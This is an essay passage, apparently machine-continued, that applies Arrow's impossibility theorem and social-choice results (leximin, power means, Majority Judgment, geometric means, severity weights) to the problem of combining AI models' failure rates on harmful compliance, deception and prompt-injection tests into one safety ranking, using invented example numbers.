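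Okasha considered the choice between squares and fourth powers separate from Sen's escape, because choosing a measure is a different question from which ways of re-expressing it are harmless. As far as Arrow's theorem is concerned, he is right. Once a publisher has fixed the tests, the rates have a real zero and the impossibility no longer applies. But the publisher also has to justify the choice of tests, because a rule can meet every formal condition and still rank the models differently after 10 tries than after 11.

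One could even argue that failure rates meet a stronger condition than Okasha's reply requires. He described probabilities as having an *absolute scale*, on which even the unit is fixed. Stegenga agreed that criteria would be comparable if they all had absolute scales, but denied that criteria for theories do. Like a probability, a failure rate is a share, so it seems to have an absolute scale too, which would make 5% on one test comparable with 5% on another.

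A failure rate is an absolute measure of what happened in a test. If a model fails 10 of 100 trials, its rate is 10% under any convention. But publishers use the rate to measure danger, and for that purpose it isn't absolute. If the evaluators had added 100 easy trials and the model had passed them all, its rate would have been 5%, though it would have been just as dangerous.

Okasha wrote that he saw little real disagreement between the two philosophers, because he had also said that Sen's escape is available in some cases but not in others.

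Stegenga also pointed out that an election has a definite list of voters, whereas philosophers have proposed many different lists of criteria for theories and can divide any criterion into narrower ones. He thought this probably made no difference to the impossibility, which holds for any such list, but it can change a ranking by average. If a publisher replaces the prompt injection criterion with two, one for emails and one for web pages, and every model has the same rate on both, the sums become 71 for A, 70 for B and 60 for C. The order changes from B, C, A to C, B, A. If the publisher divides harmful compliance in the same way, the order becomes B, A, C.

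### Verdicts instead of percentages

A publisher who can't show that two tests are equally difficult can still declare which results count as equally bad. Gaertner and Wüthrich suggested this approach for scientific theories in *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts* (2015). They start with the example of a committee choosing which research proposals to fund. Each member puts every proposal into a category, from excellent to fail. Each category is worth a number of points, and the proposals with the most points win.

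In Gaertner and Wüthrich's scheme for theories, Kuhn's criteria take the place of the committee members. A scientist gives each theory a verdict on each criterion, such as "very high", "satisfactory" or "insufficient". The standards can differ between criteria. A theory might earn a "high" for accuracy by matching the data to a certain number of decimal places, and a "high" for simplicity by having a main equation with a neat solution. Once given, a verdict means the same on every criterion, or in their words, "sufficient means sufficient". The method then ranks theories for every set of verdicts, and the order of two theories doesn't depend on a third.

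Here is how a safety publisher might apply the idea to the running example, with invented cut-offs:

| Criterion | Acceptable | Worrying | Severe | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | up to 1% | up to 5% | above 5% | acceptable | worrying | severe |
| Deception | up to 5% | up to 20% | above 20% | severe | worrying | worrying |
| Prompt injection | up to 10% | up to 30% | above 30% | worrying | worrying | worrying |

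The cut-offs can account for both a test's difficulty and its importance. This publisher tolerates a failure rate ten times as high on prompt injection as on harmful compliance, perhaps because the prompt injection test is harder or because its failures do less damage. Readers don't need to know which reason applies, but knowing would help them object to the cut-offs.

Cut-offs also still work when a test changes, provided that the publisher adjusts them to match. If the evaluators switch to ten independent tries, the equivalent cut-offs for prompt injection rise from 10% and 30% to 65.1% and 97.2%. The new rates of 89.3%, 96.3% and 72.1% still fall between them, so no verdict changes.

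The publisher could get a ranking by giving 0 points for "acceptable", 1 for "worrying" and 2 for "severe", with the lowest total winning. A and B then get 3 points each and C gets 4. But if "severe" is worth 3 points, A gets 4 and B gets 3, so B wins. If "worrying" is worth 2 points and "severe" 3, A gets 5 and B gets 6, so A wins. Boyer Kassem objects to this kind of scoring because nothing justifies the numbers. We know from the verdicts that "severe" is worse than "worrying", but not how much worse.

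He prefers *Majority Judgment*, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. It uses only the order of the verdicts. Each model's overall verdict is its middle one, which here is "worrying" for all three. To break the tie, the method compares the verdicts on either side of the middle. A has "acceptable" and "severe", while B has two "worrying" verdicts. When neither pair is plainly better, the model whose verdicts are closer together ranks higher, so B goes above A. C ranks last because its pair, "worrying" and "severe", is plainly worse than A's.

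Boyer Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining verdicts meet conditions like Arrow's. To choose among them, he asks which rules limit the effect of a mistaken verdict. Suppose A ranks above B overall, but one criterion favours B. A mistake that exaggerates B's advantage on that criterion shouldn't improve B's overall verdict or worsen A's. No rule guarantees this for every pair while also meeting the other conditions. Majority Judgment is the only one that guarantees it for *polarised* pairs, where the better a criterion's verdict on one option, the worse its verdict on the other.

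Resistance to mistakes would be useful in safety testing, where one badly scored test can distort an average. But Majority Judgment gets this resistance by giving little weight to extreme verdicts, which may matter most in safety. A model that complied with every harmful request would still be rated "acceptable" overall, and would rank above B, if it was acceptable on deception and prompt injection.

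### The price of the cut-offs

The cut-offs also affect the order. If the publisher accepts deception rates of up to 10% instead of 5%, B improves to "acceptable" on deception and comes first. If the publisher keeps the 5% limit but calls any prompt injection rate above 25% severe, B drops to "severe" on prompt injection and A comes first. Both results hold under Majority Judgment and under any system that deducts more points for worse verdicts. A publisher could defend any of these three sets of cut-offs, and the models' failure rates are the same in each case.

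The number of verdicts can matter as much as where they begin and end. Gaertner and Wüthrich describe two scientists, Anna and Peter, who compare two theories on three criteria. They agree that the first theory is better on one criterion and the second is better on the other two. Anna uses three verdicts, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. She gives the first theory 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the second 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, a tie. Peter uses two verdicts, worth 2 and 1 points. He gives the first theory 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the second 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the second wins.

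Engineers have noticed the same problem. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, compared three designs on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. When they rated each design from 1 ("inadequate") to 5 ("excellent") on each criterion, the totals were 14, 13 and 11. When they instead gave 3 points to the best design on each criterion, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the worst, the totals were 8, 9 and 7, and the second design won. The scales differ in more than length, though, because a design's rank depends on the other designs and a rating of "inadequate" doesn't.

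Coarse verdicts can also violate weak Pareto. Suppose one model has failure rates of 6%, 21% and 31% on three criteria, and another fails 90% of the time on all three. All these rates count as severe, so the models tie, although the first has a lower rate on every criterion. Gaertner and Wüthrich avoid this by requiring that a theory that does better on a criterion always gets a better verdict on it. To rank 20 models whose rates are all different, a publisher would then need at least 20 verdicts. Naming 20 degrees of badness would be hard, and explaining why each is equally bad for deception and for prompt injection would be harder.

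The publisher also has to decide who gives the verdicts. If several experts do, the order in which the publisher combines their verdicts can change the result. In Boyer Kassem's example, three scientists grade two theories as "good" or "fair" on three criteria. If the publisher takes each scientist's middle grade first, and then the middle of those three, the first theory is good and the second is fair. If the publisher takes the middle grade on each criterion first, and then the middle of those three, the first theory is fair and the second is good.

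### The same argument among engineers

Engineers have argued about Arrow's theorem since the 1990s because they often choose between designs by scoring each one on several criteria and adding up the scores. In *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, Gaertner (2018) reviewed their debate alongside the one in philosophy and found many of the same arguments in both, although neither field seemed to know about the other's debate.

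Scott and Antonsson (1999) argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies to engineering only indirectly, because many design methods compare how strongly each criterion favours a design. They also thought the structure of engineering criteria would prevent trouble, since for nearly every criterion less is better, more is better, or some target value is best.

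Gaertner showed that this isn't enough. He ranked four options of increasing power, *a* to *d*, on three criteria. The orders were *a, b, c, d* by weight, *c, b, d, a* by power relative to weight, and *d, a, b, c* by cost. Majority counting then puts *a* above *b*, *b* above *d*, and *d* above *a*, which is a cycle. The running example also produces a cycle, even though less is better on all three of its criteria.

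Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully to design criteria, because combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes. He noted that design criteria, unlike voters, rarely count equally.

Jacobs and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about what information the engineers have. People who assume that the criteria are comparable will find that the theorem doesn't apply, while those who assume otherwise will find that it does. They added that rescaling the scores to a common range doesn't settle the matter, because choosing a scaling method raises the same question of comparability.

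They also doubted that engineers could score designs on a ratio scale, because a score for an unbuilt design is a judgment about how good it will be. This doubt applies less to failure rates, because evaluators count the failures of models that already exist. But users still rely on the results to predict how the models will behave.

Jacobs and colleagues expected engineering criteria to be comparable only very rarely. One reason is that trade-offs may hold only within limits. Extra production speed can make up for a slightly weaker product, but not for one that breaks. Another reason is that people believe some moral values must not be traded away, and engineers increasingly have to consider values such as safety.

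The limits on trade-offs apply to AI models too. Many people would accept a prompt injection failure rate a few points higher in exchange for a large cut in deception, but not if the model already failed most prompt injection tests. An average allows the same trade whatever the starting failure rate.

Reluctance to trade away safety is less of an obstacle than it looks, because every criterion in the running example concerns safety. Refusing to trade safety for profit doesn't help a publisher choose between reducing deception and reducing harmful compliance.

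Jacobs and colleagues also pointed out that economists compare the same thing, well-being, across people, whereas design criteria may serve different values. Safety criteria may be closer to the economists' case. If harmful compliance, deception and prompt injection are all bad only because they harm people, a publisher could try to use harm as a common measure and estimate how much each kind of failure causes. Someone who thinks deception is wrong even when it harms no one would say that this estimate leaves something out.

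## Which scoring rules become possible, and what does each one assume?

Arrow's impossibility no longer applies to a publisher who can compare failure rates across criteria, whether through estimated harm or in some other way. But the rules available to the publisher depend on the kind of comparison. Since the 1970s economists have worked out which rules fit each kind, and Blackorby and Bossert bring the main results together.

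The results concern well-being, where a higher number is better. They carry over to failure rates if we put a minus sign in front of each rate, so that −10 is better than −30. Most of the results assume two conditions. The first is weak Pareto or the stricter *strong Pareto*, under which a model also ranks higher if it does better on some criteria and worse on none. The second is anonymity, which requires the rule to treat all criteria alike. Under anonymity, a model with failure rates of 1%, 30% and 20% on the three tests ranks level with one that has 30%, 20% and 1%. This is hard to accept when the tests cover different kinds of danger, but the theorems are simplest when they assume it.

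### Comparing levels

Suppose the publisher can say which of any two failure rates is worse, even on different criteria, but not by how much. The ranking must then stay the same if someone applies the same increasing function to the rates on every criterion. One such function converts the chance of failure in one try to the chance of at least one failure in ten independent tries. Evaluators can apply it to all three tests, but applying it to prompt injection alone breaks the assumption.

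With anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, only one family of rules remains. The publisher sorts each model's rates from worst to best, picks a position in that list, and ranks the models by the rate they have there. The running example has three positions:

| Position | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate | 30% | 28% | 20% | C, B, A |
| Middle rate | 20% | 10% | 16% | B, C, A |
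| Best rate | 1% | 4% | 12% | A, B, C |

Each position produces a different winner, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The publisher can't use a rule that lets a gain on one criterion exactly make up for a loss on another. Suppose a rule ranked a model with rates of 5% and 30% level with one that has 10% and 20%. Some increasing function turns 5 into 6 and 30 into 90 and leaves 10 and 20 unchanged. The rule must then also rank a model with 6% and 90% level with the one that has 10% and 20%, and therefore level with the one that has 5% and 30%. But 6% and 90% is worse on both criteria than 5% and 30%, so ranking them level violates weak Pareto.

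Roberts describes how economists usually arrive at *maximin*, by requiring the rule to give badly-off people at least as much weight as well-off ones. Maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, judges a society by its worst-off member. This defence doesn't transfer to safety scoring, because a criterion with a high failure rate isn't a person with a claim to help. A better defence for safety is that attackers choose where to attack. If an attacker can trick a model either with a direct request or through a web page, the higher of the two success rates matters most. Deception fits this defence less well, because no attacker decides when a model misleads its own user.

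The drawback is that a tenth of a percentage point on the worst criterion outweighs everything else. A model that fails 29.9% of the time on all three tests would rank above A, even though A fails only 1% of the time on harmful compliance. The rule also violates strong Pareto. If C's developer cut C's rates for deception and prompt injection to zero, C's score would stay at 20% because that is its rate for harmful compliance.

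*Leximin* fixes the second fault. It compares models by their worst rates, then by their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. When evaluators added 100 easy trials to the previous section's deception test, the worst rates of A and C tied at 20%. Leximin ranks C ahead because its second-worst rate is 12%, compared with 15% for A. In the original table, leximin ranks the models C, B, A, the same order as the worst rate alone.

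Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that leximin is the only rule that meets a certain list of conditions, given at least three criteria and comparable levels. Besides anonymity and strong Pareto, the list has two conditions that come up again below:

- *Minimal equity.* In at least one comparison where two models differ on only two criteria, and one model's two rates lie between the other's, the rule doesn't rank the more lopsided model higher. This excludes rules that start from the best rate.
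- *Separability.* If two models have the same rate on some criterion, their order doesn't depend on what that shared rate is.

Separability is harder to justify when one of the measures is deception. If two models both mislead people in half of all trials, their developers may be slow to notice other failures, so a publisher might care more about how the models differ on other measures.

Leximin isn't continuous. A model with failure rates of 20%, 0% and 0% ranks above one with 20%, 19% and 19%, but if the first model's 20% rises to 20.1%, it ranks below the second. On tests of 100 or 1,000 trials, a single extra failure can cause this reversal.

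### Comparing differences

A publisher who wants a gain on one criterion to make up for a loss on another has to assume that gaps can be compared across criteria, so that a one-point gap in deception matters as much as a one-point gap in prompt injection, or some fixed multiple as much. Each criterion may still have its own arbitrary zero. Under this assumption, d'Aspremont and Gevers found that the only rules compatible with Arrow's other conditions are weighted sums. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives the same order as the average. In the running example, that order is B, C, A.

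The sum and the worst rate rest on different assumptions. Suppose five of the 100 deception trials are faulty, and the scoring program marks every model as failing them. Once the evaluators count those five as passes, the deception rates fall to 25%, 5% and 11%. The sums become 46, 37 and 43, so the order is still B, C, A, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the differences between their sums. The worst rates become 25%, 28% and 20%, which changes their order from C, B, A to C, A, B.

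If levels are comparable as well as differences, only two kinds of rule satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability, as Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978. One is leximin. The other follows the sum whenever the sums differ, but may break ties in some other way. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum.

For A, B and C, a publisher who can compare everything about the scales except their zero and their unit therefore has two orders to choose from, B, C, A or C, B, A. The choice depends on whether improvement elsewhere can make up for a high failure rate. The sum allows this for any failure rate if the improvement is large enough, whereas leximin always ranks the model with the higher worst failure rate lower.

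Weighing gaps against each other also requires knowing more than their order. B leads A by 20 points on deception and trails by 8 and 3 on the other two tests, so its lead is larger than its two deficits combined. If the gaps were 20, 19 and 18, their order would be the same but the combined deficits would be larger than the lead. A publisher who knew only the order couldn't tell these cases apart. Roberts proved that a rule that must rank two models from the order of their gaps alone has to add up exactly two criteria with equal weight and ignore the rest.

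The usual solution is to bring in other models. If D's lead over E on one criterion is exactly as bad as the two smaller gaps combined, the publisher can measure other gaps against it. Roberts points out that economists do this without noticing, and that it lets supposedly irrelevant alternatives help determine the size of a gap. Percentages hide this step because they already give each gap a numerical size, but those sizes are useful only if a percentage point represents the same amount of harm on every test.

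### A real zero and a free exponent

Failure rates have a real zero. If the criteria also share a unit, the publisher can compare ratios across them and say, for example, that A's deception rate is one and a half times its prompt injection rate. The only change that preserves these ratios is multiplying every rate on every criterion by the same number.

With anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability, and at least three criteria, the remaining rules are power means. For rates *x*, *y* and *z*, the score is

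M = ((xʳ + yʳ + zʳ) / 3)^(1/r)

where the exponent *r* can be any positive number. An exponent of 1 gives the average. As *r* grows, the score approaches the worst rate. As *r* shrinks towards zero, it approaches the *geometric mean*, which for three criteria is the cube root of the product of the rates.

| Exponent | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 15.7 | A, B, C |
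| 0.5 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 15.8 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 20.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | C, B, A |

The order of the three models changes at exponents of about 0.30, 0.83 and 1.64. Any of them can come first, depending on the exponent, and all of these rules meet the same conditions.

The exponent determines how much a cut in a rate counts at different points on the scale. With an exponent of 2, a cut from 30% to 20% counts five times as much as a cut from 10% to 0%. With an exponent of 0.5, a cut from 30% to 20% counts about as much as a cut from 1% to 0%.

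An exponent of 1 is reasonable if every failure does the same damage, since a model that handles a million conversations then does twice the damage at twice the failure rate. A larger exponent would suit failures that each do more damage as they become more frequent, for example if a company's staff can catch a few bad answers a day but not hundreds. A smaller one would suit failures where the first few do most of the damage, such as leaking dangerous instructions that anyone can then copy. Choosing an exponent therefore means assuming how damage grows with the number of failures. That may differ between criteria, but a power mean uses the same exponent for all of them.

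A related family suits a publisher who thinks a point has a fixed meaning but the zero is arbitrary. The score is the sum eᵞˣ + eᵞʸ + eᵞᶻ, where *γ* is another free number and a higher total is worse. With rates in percentage points, a *γ* of 0.04 gives the order B, C, A and a *γ* of 0.05 gives C, B, A.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Everything so far depends on comparing levels or gaps on one criterion with those on another. A publisher who finds that impossible can still compare proportions, as Okasha suggested for scientific theories. Environmental economists have used the same idea. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch used pollution figures from the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. With phosphorus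 measured in units a tenth as large, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean fell in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the new ones.

The formal assumption is that each criterion has its own ratio scale, so halving all the deception rates while leaving the other criteria's scores unchanged must not change the ranking. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) identifies which continuous rules meet this condition. The answer depends on which values the scores can take.

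| Possible scores | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive numbers only | Products with no negative exponents | Products with all exponents positive |
| Zero and positive numbers | Products with no negative exponents | No rule |
| All numbers, including negative ones | One criterion decides everything | No rule |

A product here means xᵃ·yᵇ·zᶜ, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. An exponent of zero removes a criterion, so avoiding a dictator requires at least two positive exponents. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, and the rule is then the geometric mean. It gives 8.4% for A, 10.4% for B and 15.7% for C, so A comes first, whereas ranking by the worst rate put C first and ranking by the average put B first.

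All three kinds of score in the theorem can exceed 1, whereas a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, but the result still holds for failure rates. Any rule for rates between 0% and 100% can be extended to larger numbers by dividing every number in two lists by the same figure, large enough to bring them all below 100%, and ranking the original lists as the rule ranks the smaller ones. The choice of figure doesn't matter because the rule ignores changes of unit. The extended rule meets all of Weymark and Tsui's conditions, so it must be a product, and so must the original rule. The theorem applies even though failure rates are bad and well-being is good, because one can apply it to the ranking from worst to best.

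The situation is different when scores can be negative, as they can be in safety testing. Suppose a publisher scores each model by its improvement on the developer's previous one, so that a model that got worse has a negative score. One model gains 20 points on deception and loses 1 on prompt injection, while another gains 1 and loses 20. Changing the units on each criterion turns the first model's scores into the second's and leaves a score of zero, meaning no change, at zero. The rule must therefore rank both models the same way against no change, regardless of the sizes of their gains and losses. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) starts from this observation and gives a fairly simple proof that one criterion must then decide every comparison.

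*Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* concludes that when scores are comparable within groups but not between them, one group alone determines the ranking. (This can't hold for separate ratio scales without negative numbers, where products still work.) Suppose harmful compliance and prompt injection shared a scale, while deception were an expert's rating with an arbitrary zero and unit. The publisher could rank the models by their sums on the shared scale, which are 21 for A and 32 for both B and C, or by deception, where the order is B, C, A. No rule of this kind would take account of both.

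### What the geometric mean hides

If the harmful-compliance test had 100 trials, A failed one of them. With one more failure, the product of A's rates would have been 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 instead of 600, and B would have come first with a product of 4 × 10 × 28 = 1,120.

If A had failed none, its product would have been zero, and no other model could have beaten it. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time, so some zeros will occur by luck. A single zero also makes the product zero whatever the other failure rates are. A model that never complied with harmful requests but deceived people in 95% of trials and followed 95% of prompt injections would therefore rank above A, B and C.

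Adding a small number to every rate before multiplying gets rid of the zeros, but the ranking can then depend on the number chosen. In the running example, adding 2 points to every rate keeps A in first place, but adding 3 points puts B first.

The zeros also explain why strong Pareto can't be satisfied in the second row of the theorem's table. Suppose there are two criteria, and one model never fails on the first while another never fails on the second. Each model has a positive failure rate on its other criterion, but the sizes of those rates can't count because each criterion has its own arbitrary unit. If the rule treats the criteria alike, the two models must tie. A model with failure rates of 0% and 1% therefore ties with one at 50% and 0%, and so does a model at 0% and 90%. The models at 0% and 1% and at 0% and 90% must then tie with each other, which violates strong Pareto because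 they are equal on the first criterion and 1% is better than 90% on the second. *Nash social welfare orderings (2001)* relaxes continuity, which allows further products to break ties, but a publisher would still have to decide which criterion's zero counts for more.

If the three kinds of failure were independent, multiplying their rates would give the chance that a model fails all three trials, one of each kind. That chance is 0.06% for A, 0.11% for B and 0.38% for C. It would be the right number for three safeguards in a row, where harm happens only if all of them fail. But harmful compliance, deception and prompt injection can each do damage alone.

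A publisher who worries about any failure should multiply pass rates instead. A passes 99%, 70% and 80% of its trials, so its chance of getting through one trial of each kind without a failure is 55.4%. The chance is 62.2% for B and 59.1% for C, so the order is B, C, A. Pass rates also have a real zero, at a model that always fails, so the theorem applies to them too. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two zeros to use, and that choice moves A from first place to last.

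Adding trials to a test also affects the two products differently. Suppose the evaluators double the harmful-compliance test by adding 100 trials so hard that every model fails them. The failure rates on that test rise from 1%, 4% and 20% to 50.5%, 52% and 60%. C's geometric mean becomes the cube root of 60 × 16 × 12, or 22.6%, while B's is 24.4% and A's is 31.2%, so the order changes to C, B, A. Multiplying pass rates still gives B, C, A, because every pass rate on that test has halved. The 100 easy trials that the evaluators added to the deception test in the previous section don't change the order by the product of failure rates, but they change the order by the product of pass rates to A, B, C.

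Trials like these are common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index (2026)* ran 16 AI systems on a large collection of benchmarks for agents. In the 52 benchmarks with at least ten tasks, every system got the same score on an average of 11% of the tasks. Such tasks don't show which system is better, but they affect the result of almost any rule that uses numbers unless a publisher removes them.

### How many criteria are there?

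Anonymity requires a rule to treat all criteria alike, but it isn't clear how many criteria there are. As the previous section showed, splitting prompt injection into two tests with the same rates moves first place under the sum from B to C.

The geometric mean still ranks the models A, B, C after one split, but it puts C first if the publisher includes five copies of the prompt injection test, where C has the lowest rate (12%). Ranking by worst rate gives the same result however often the publisher copies a test, but the result can change when the two halves of a split test differ. Suppose the publisher divides deception into lies about facts and lies about the model's own actions. A and B keep their old rates on both, while C's 16% turns out to be 31% on one and 1% on the other. The worst rates are now 30%, 28% and 31%, and C falls from first place to last. Under this rule, testing in finer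 detail gives worse results, especially for models with uneven records.

Looking for a natural list of criteria and counting each item once runs into a problem like one Okasha discusses in connection with Kuhn, who noticed that "simplicity" is ambiguous. Copernicus's theory was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took as much work with either. Dividing simplicity into two criteria removes the ambiguity but makes it harder to decide how to weigh them. Similarly, the more precisely evaluators define their tests for deception, the more tests they have, and an anonymous rule gives each test equal weight.

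The choice of benchmarks can affect a combined ranking. *BenchScope (2026)* examined a leaderboard that combines six capability benchmarks, two of which ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing one of those two left the overall order mostly unchanged, and nine of the top ten models stayed there. But the leader dropped to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. When only three benchmarks were kept, chosen to be as independent as possible, five of the original top ten models remained in the top ten.

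Benchmarks with different names also do not reliably measure different things. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* tried to predict hidden task results, either from other tasks in the same benchmark or from other benchmarks. Tasks from the same benchmark predicted better in 37 of 54 cases, and other benchmarks predicted better in the remaining 17.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces (2025)* starts from the premise that tasks need not be treated equally, and looks for weights that don't reward near-duplicate tests. Rules that guard only against exact copies aren't enough, because they stop working when two tests differ slightly. Weighting by similarity is a sensible way to handle redundancy, but it doesn't account for the size of the danger each test covers, which can differ greatly even between tests that give very different rankings.

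If the publisher drops anonymity, the sum becomes a weighted sum and the geometric mean becomes a product with unequal exponents, so someone has to choose the weights.

### What comparability still leaves out

Roberts thinks economists have been too pleased with the escape from Arrow's theorem. Even when both levels and differences are comparable, the remaining rules can't reflect much that people care about.

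These rules can't respond to how bad things are overall. Adding a constant to everybody's well-being changes no comparison of levels or gaps, so a rule must treat a very poor society like a very rich one. In the running example, adding 40 percentage points to all nine rates would give models A, B and C worst rates of 70%, 68% and 60% and averages of 57%, 54% and 56%. The order by worst rate would still be C, B, A, and the order by average would still be B, C, A. No rule of this kind suits a publisher who would accept trade-offs at today's rates but would want to look only at the worst criterion if every model failed more than half the time.

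They can penalize unevenness, but they can't penalize each extra point of it more heavily as it grows. Suppose a publisher who dislikes concentrated failures judges failure rates of 10% and 10% to be exactly as bad as 12% and 6%. Under this assumption, doubling all the rates and subtracting 10 can't change the ranking. That leaves the first pair alone and turns the second into 14% and 2%. Halving the rates and adding 5 can't change the ranking either, and it turns the second pair into 11% and 8%. The publisher must therefore judge all four pairs equally bad. A shared real zero doesn't remove all such limits. Doubling every rate must still leave the order unchanged, so a rule can't allow trade-offs below 10% and forbid them above it, as many people would want.

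Information other than the scores fares no better. Suppose a publisher adds 3 points to the average of any model whose developer refuses outside audits. B's developer refuses and C's doesn't, so B's 14 becomes 17 and C, with 16, moves ahead. If the publisher writes the rates as failures per thousand, B has 143 and C has 160, and B is ahead again. Roberts shows that, under comparable levels and differences, such information can settle a comparison outright or change the weights on the scores, but can't count as an extra item beside them. When only differences are comparable, it can't even change the weights. (A publisher could of course convert the 3 into 30, but that means knowing what an audit is worth in failures.)

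The missing rules need an outside yardstick that gives each score a fixed meaning. Roberts calls the extreme case *total comparability*, under which any rule is possible. He suggests that researchers can estimate such a yardstick. For people, they can ask what income, in some standard situation, would leave each person exactly as well off as they are now, and compare those incomes. For models, they could ask what rate of harmful compliance alone would be as bad as a 30% deception rate. The answer involves guesswork, as Roberts admits of his own example, but a publisher who uses any rule in the following table has also made some kind of guess.

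| What the publisher can compare | Rule | Order | What the publisher has to accept or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Worst rate, or leximin | C, B, A | A tenth of a point on the worst criterion outweighs any gain elsewhere |
| Differences | Sum or average | B, C, A | A point is equally bad on every test and at every rate |
| Levels and differences | Sum, or leximin | B, C, A or C, B, A | Whether gains can make up for a worse worst rate |
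| Ratios, with a shared unit | Power mean | A, B, C; B, A, C; B, C, A; or C, B, A | The exponent |
| Proportions within each criterion | Product of failure rates | A, B, C | One zero beats everything, and trials that every model fails change the order |
| Proportions within each criterion | Product of pass rates | B, C, A | Trials that every model passes change the order |

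## Can severity weights settle the ranking?

Every rule in the last table rests on a guess about how one kind of failure compares with another. A publisher could try to replace the guess with an estimate of how much harm each model would do in use. The publisher multiplies each failure rate by how often that kind of situation arises and by how much harm one failure does, then adds up the results:

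expected harm = n₁s₁f₁ + n₂s₂f₂ + n₃s₃f₃

Here *f* is a model's failure rate on a criterion, *n* is the number of times the situation arises and *s* is the harm from one failure. The product *ns* is the criterion's severity weight.

Suppose a publisher makes these invented estimates for a general chatbot, using the harm from one deceptive answer as the unit:

| Criterion | Situations per million conversations | Harm per failure | Weight |
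|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Deception | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Prompt injection | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

In a million conversations, A does 500 units of harm through harmful compliance (1% of 50,000), 3,000 through deception and 2,000 through prompt injection, for a total of 5,500. B does 5,800 and C does 12,800, so the order is A, B, C. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, so we can write them as 5, 1 and 1.

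Suppose the same models run as agents that read strangers' emails. Each failure does as much harm as before, but harmful requests arise 200 times per million conversations and injected instructions 6,000 times. The weights become 1, 1 and 3, and C comes first. Two publishers can therefore agree on every failure rate and how bad every failure is, yet publish different rankings because people use their products differently.

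| Weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 55 | 58 | 128 | A, B, C |
| 1, 1, 1 | 51 | 42 | 48 | B, C, A |
| 1, 1, 3 | 91 | 98 | 72 | C, A, B |

The weights don't have to be far apart for this to happen. With weights of 136, 88 and 169, all three models total 6,156. Raising any one weight slightly puts the model with the lowest rate on that criterion first.

Expected harm meets all of Arrow's conditions except his ban on comparing one criterion with another, for the same reasons that the plain average does. This holds only if the weights are positive and the publisher does not adjust them when new models arrive.

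A severity weight applies to a particular test, not to a type of danger in general. If evaluators add easy trials that halve every model's deception rate, the test covers a broader class of situations, which arise more often. The publisher has to estimate how often they arise and adjust the weight, or the change in the test will change the ranking.

### Where the numbers come from

Few safety tests supply what the formula needs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of trials with a given outcome, such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model,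 or gave no reason.

Even a benchmark that grades severity may not provide weights. Many use a scale such as 1 to 5 without specifying whether each step represents the same increase in harm. Suppose an evaluator rates harmful compliance 5, prompt injection 4 and deception 3. If the ratings themselves serve as weights, the totals are 175 for A, 162 for B and 196 for C, so B ranks first with the lowest total. If each level is instead twice as bad as the one below, the weights are 16, 8 and 4. The totals are then 296, 328 and 480, and A ranks first. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state whether their levels are equal steps, follow a steeper curve or mark a catastrophic threshold.

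They also recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how common each situation is in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in implied risk. In another calculation, they convert failure rates into money and put a medium-sized platform's yearly liability at around $10,000, which they intend only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A company could use such an estimate to decide whether to worry, but it is too rough to rank A and B, which differ by only 5% in the chatbot example.

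Engineers often handle such uncertainty by adding a safety margin, for example by assuming that failures will be several times as common in real use as in tests. This makes a forecast more cautious, but it can't change a ranking if the publisher applies the same margin to every criterion. If the margins differ between criteria, they act as weights.

### An index with equal weights

In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, launched a public dashboard with a Risk Index that ranks leading models. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the index, which averages each model's scores on six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest at the time, with an average of 33.6.

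The six tests cover very different things:

- usefulness in answering dual-use biology questions
- resistance to jailbreaks
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
- giving false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

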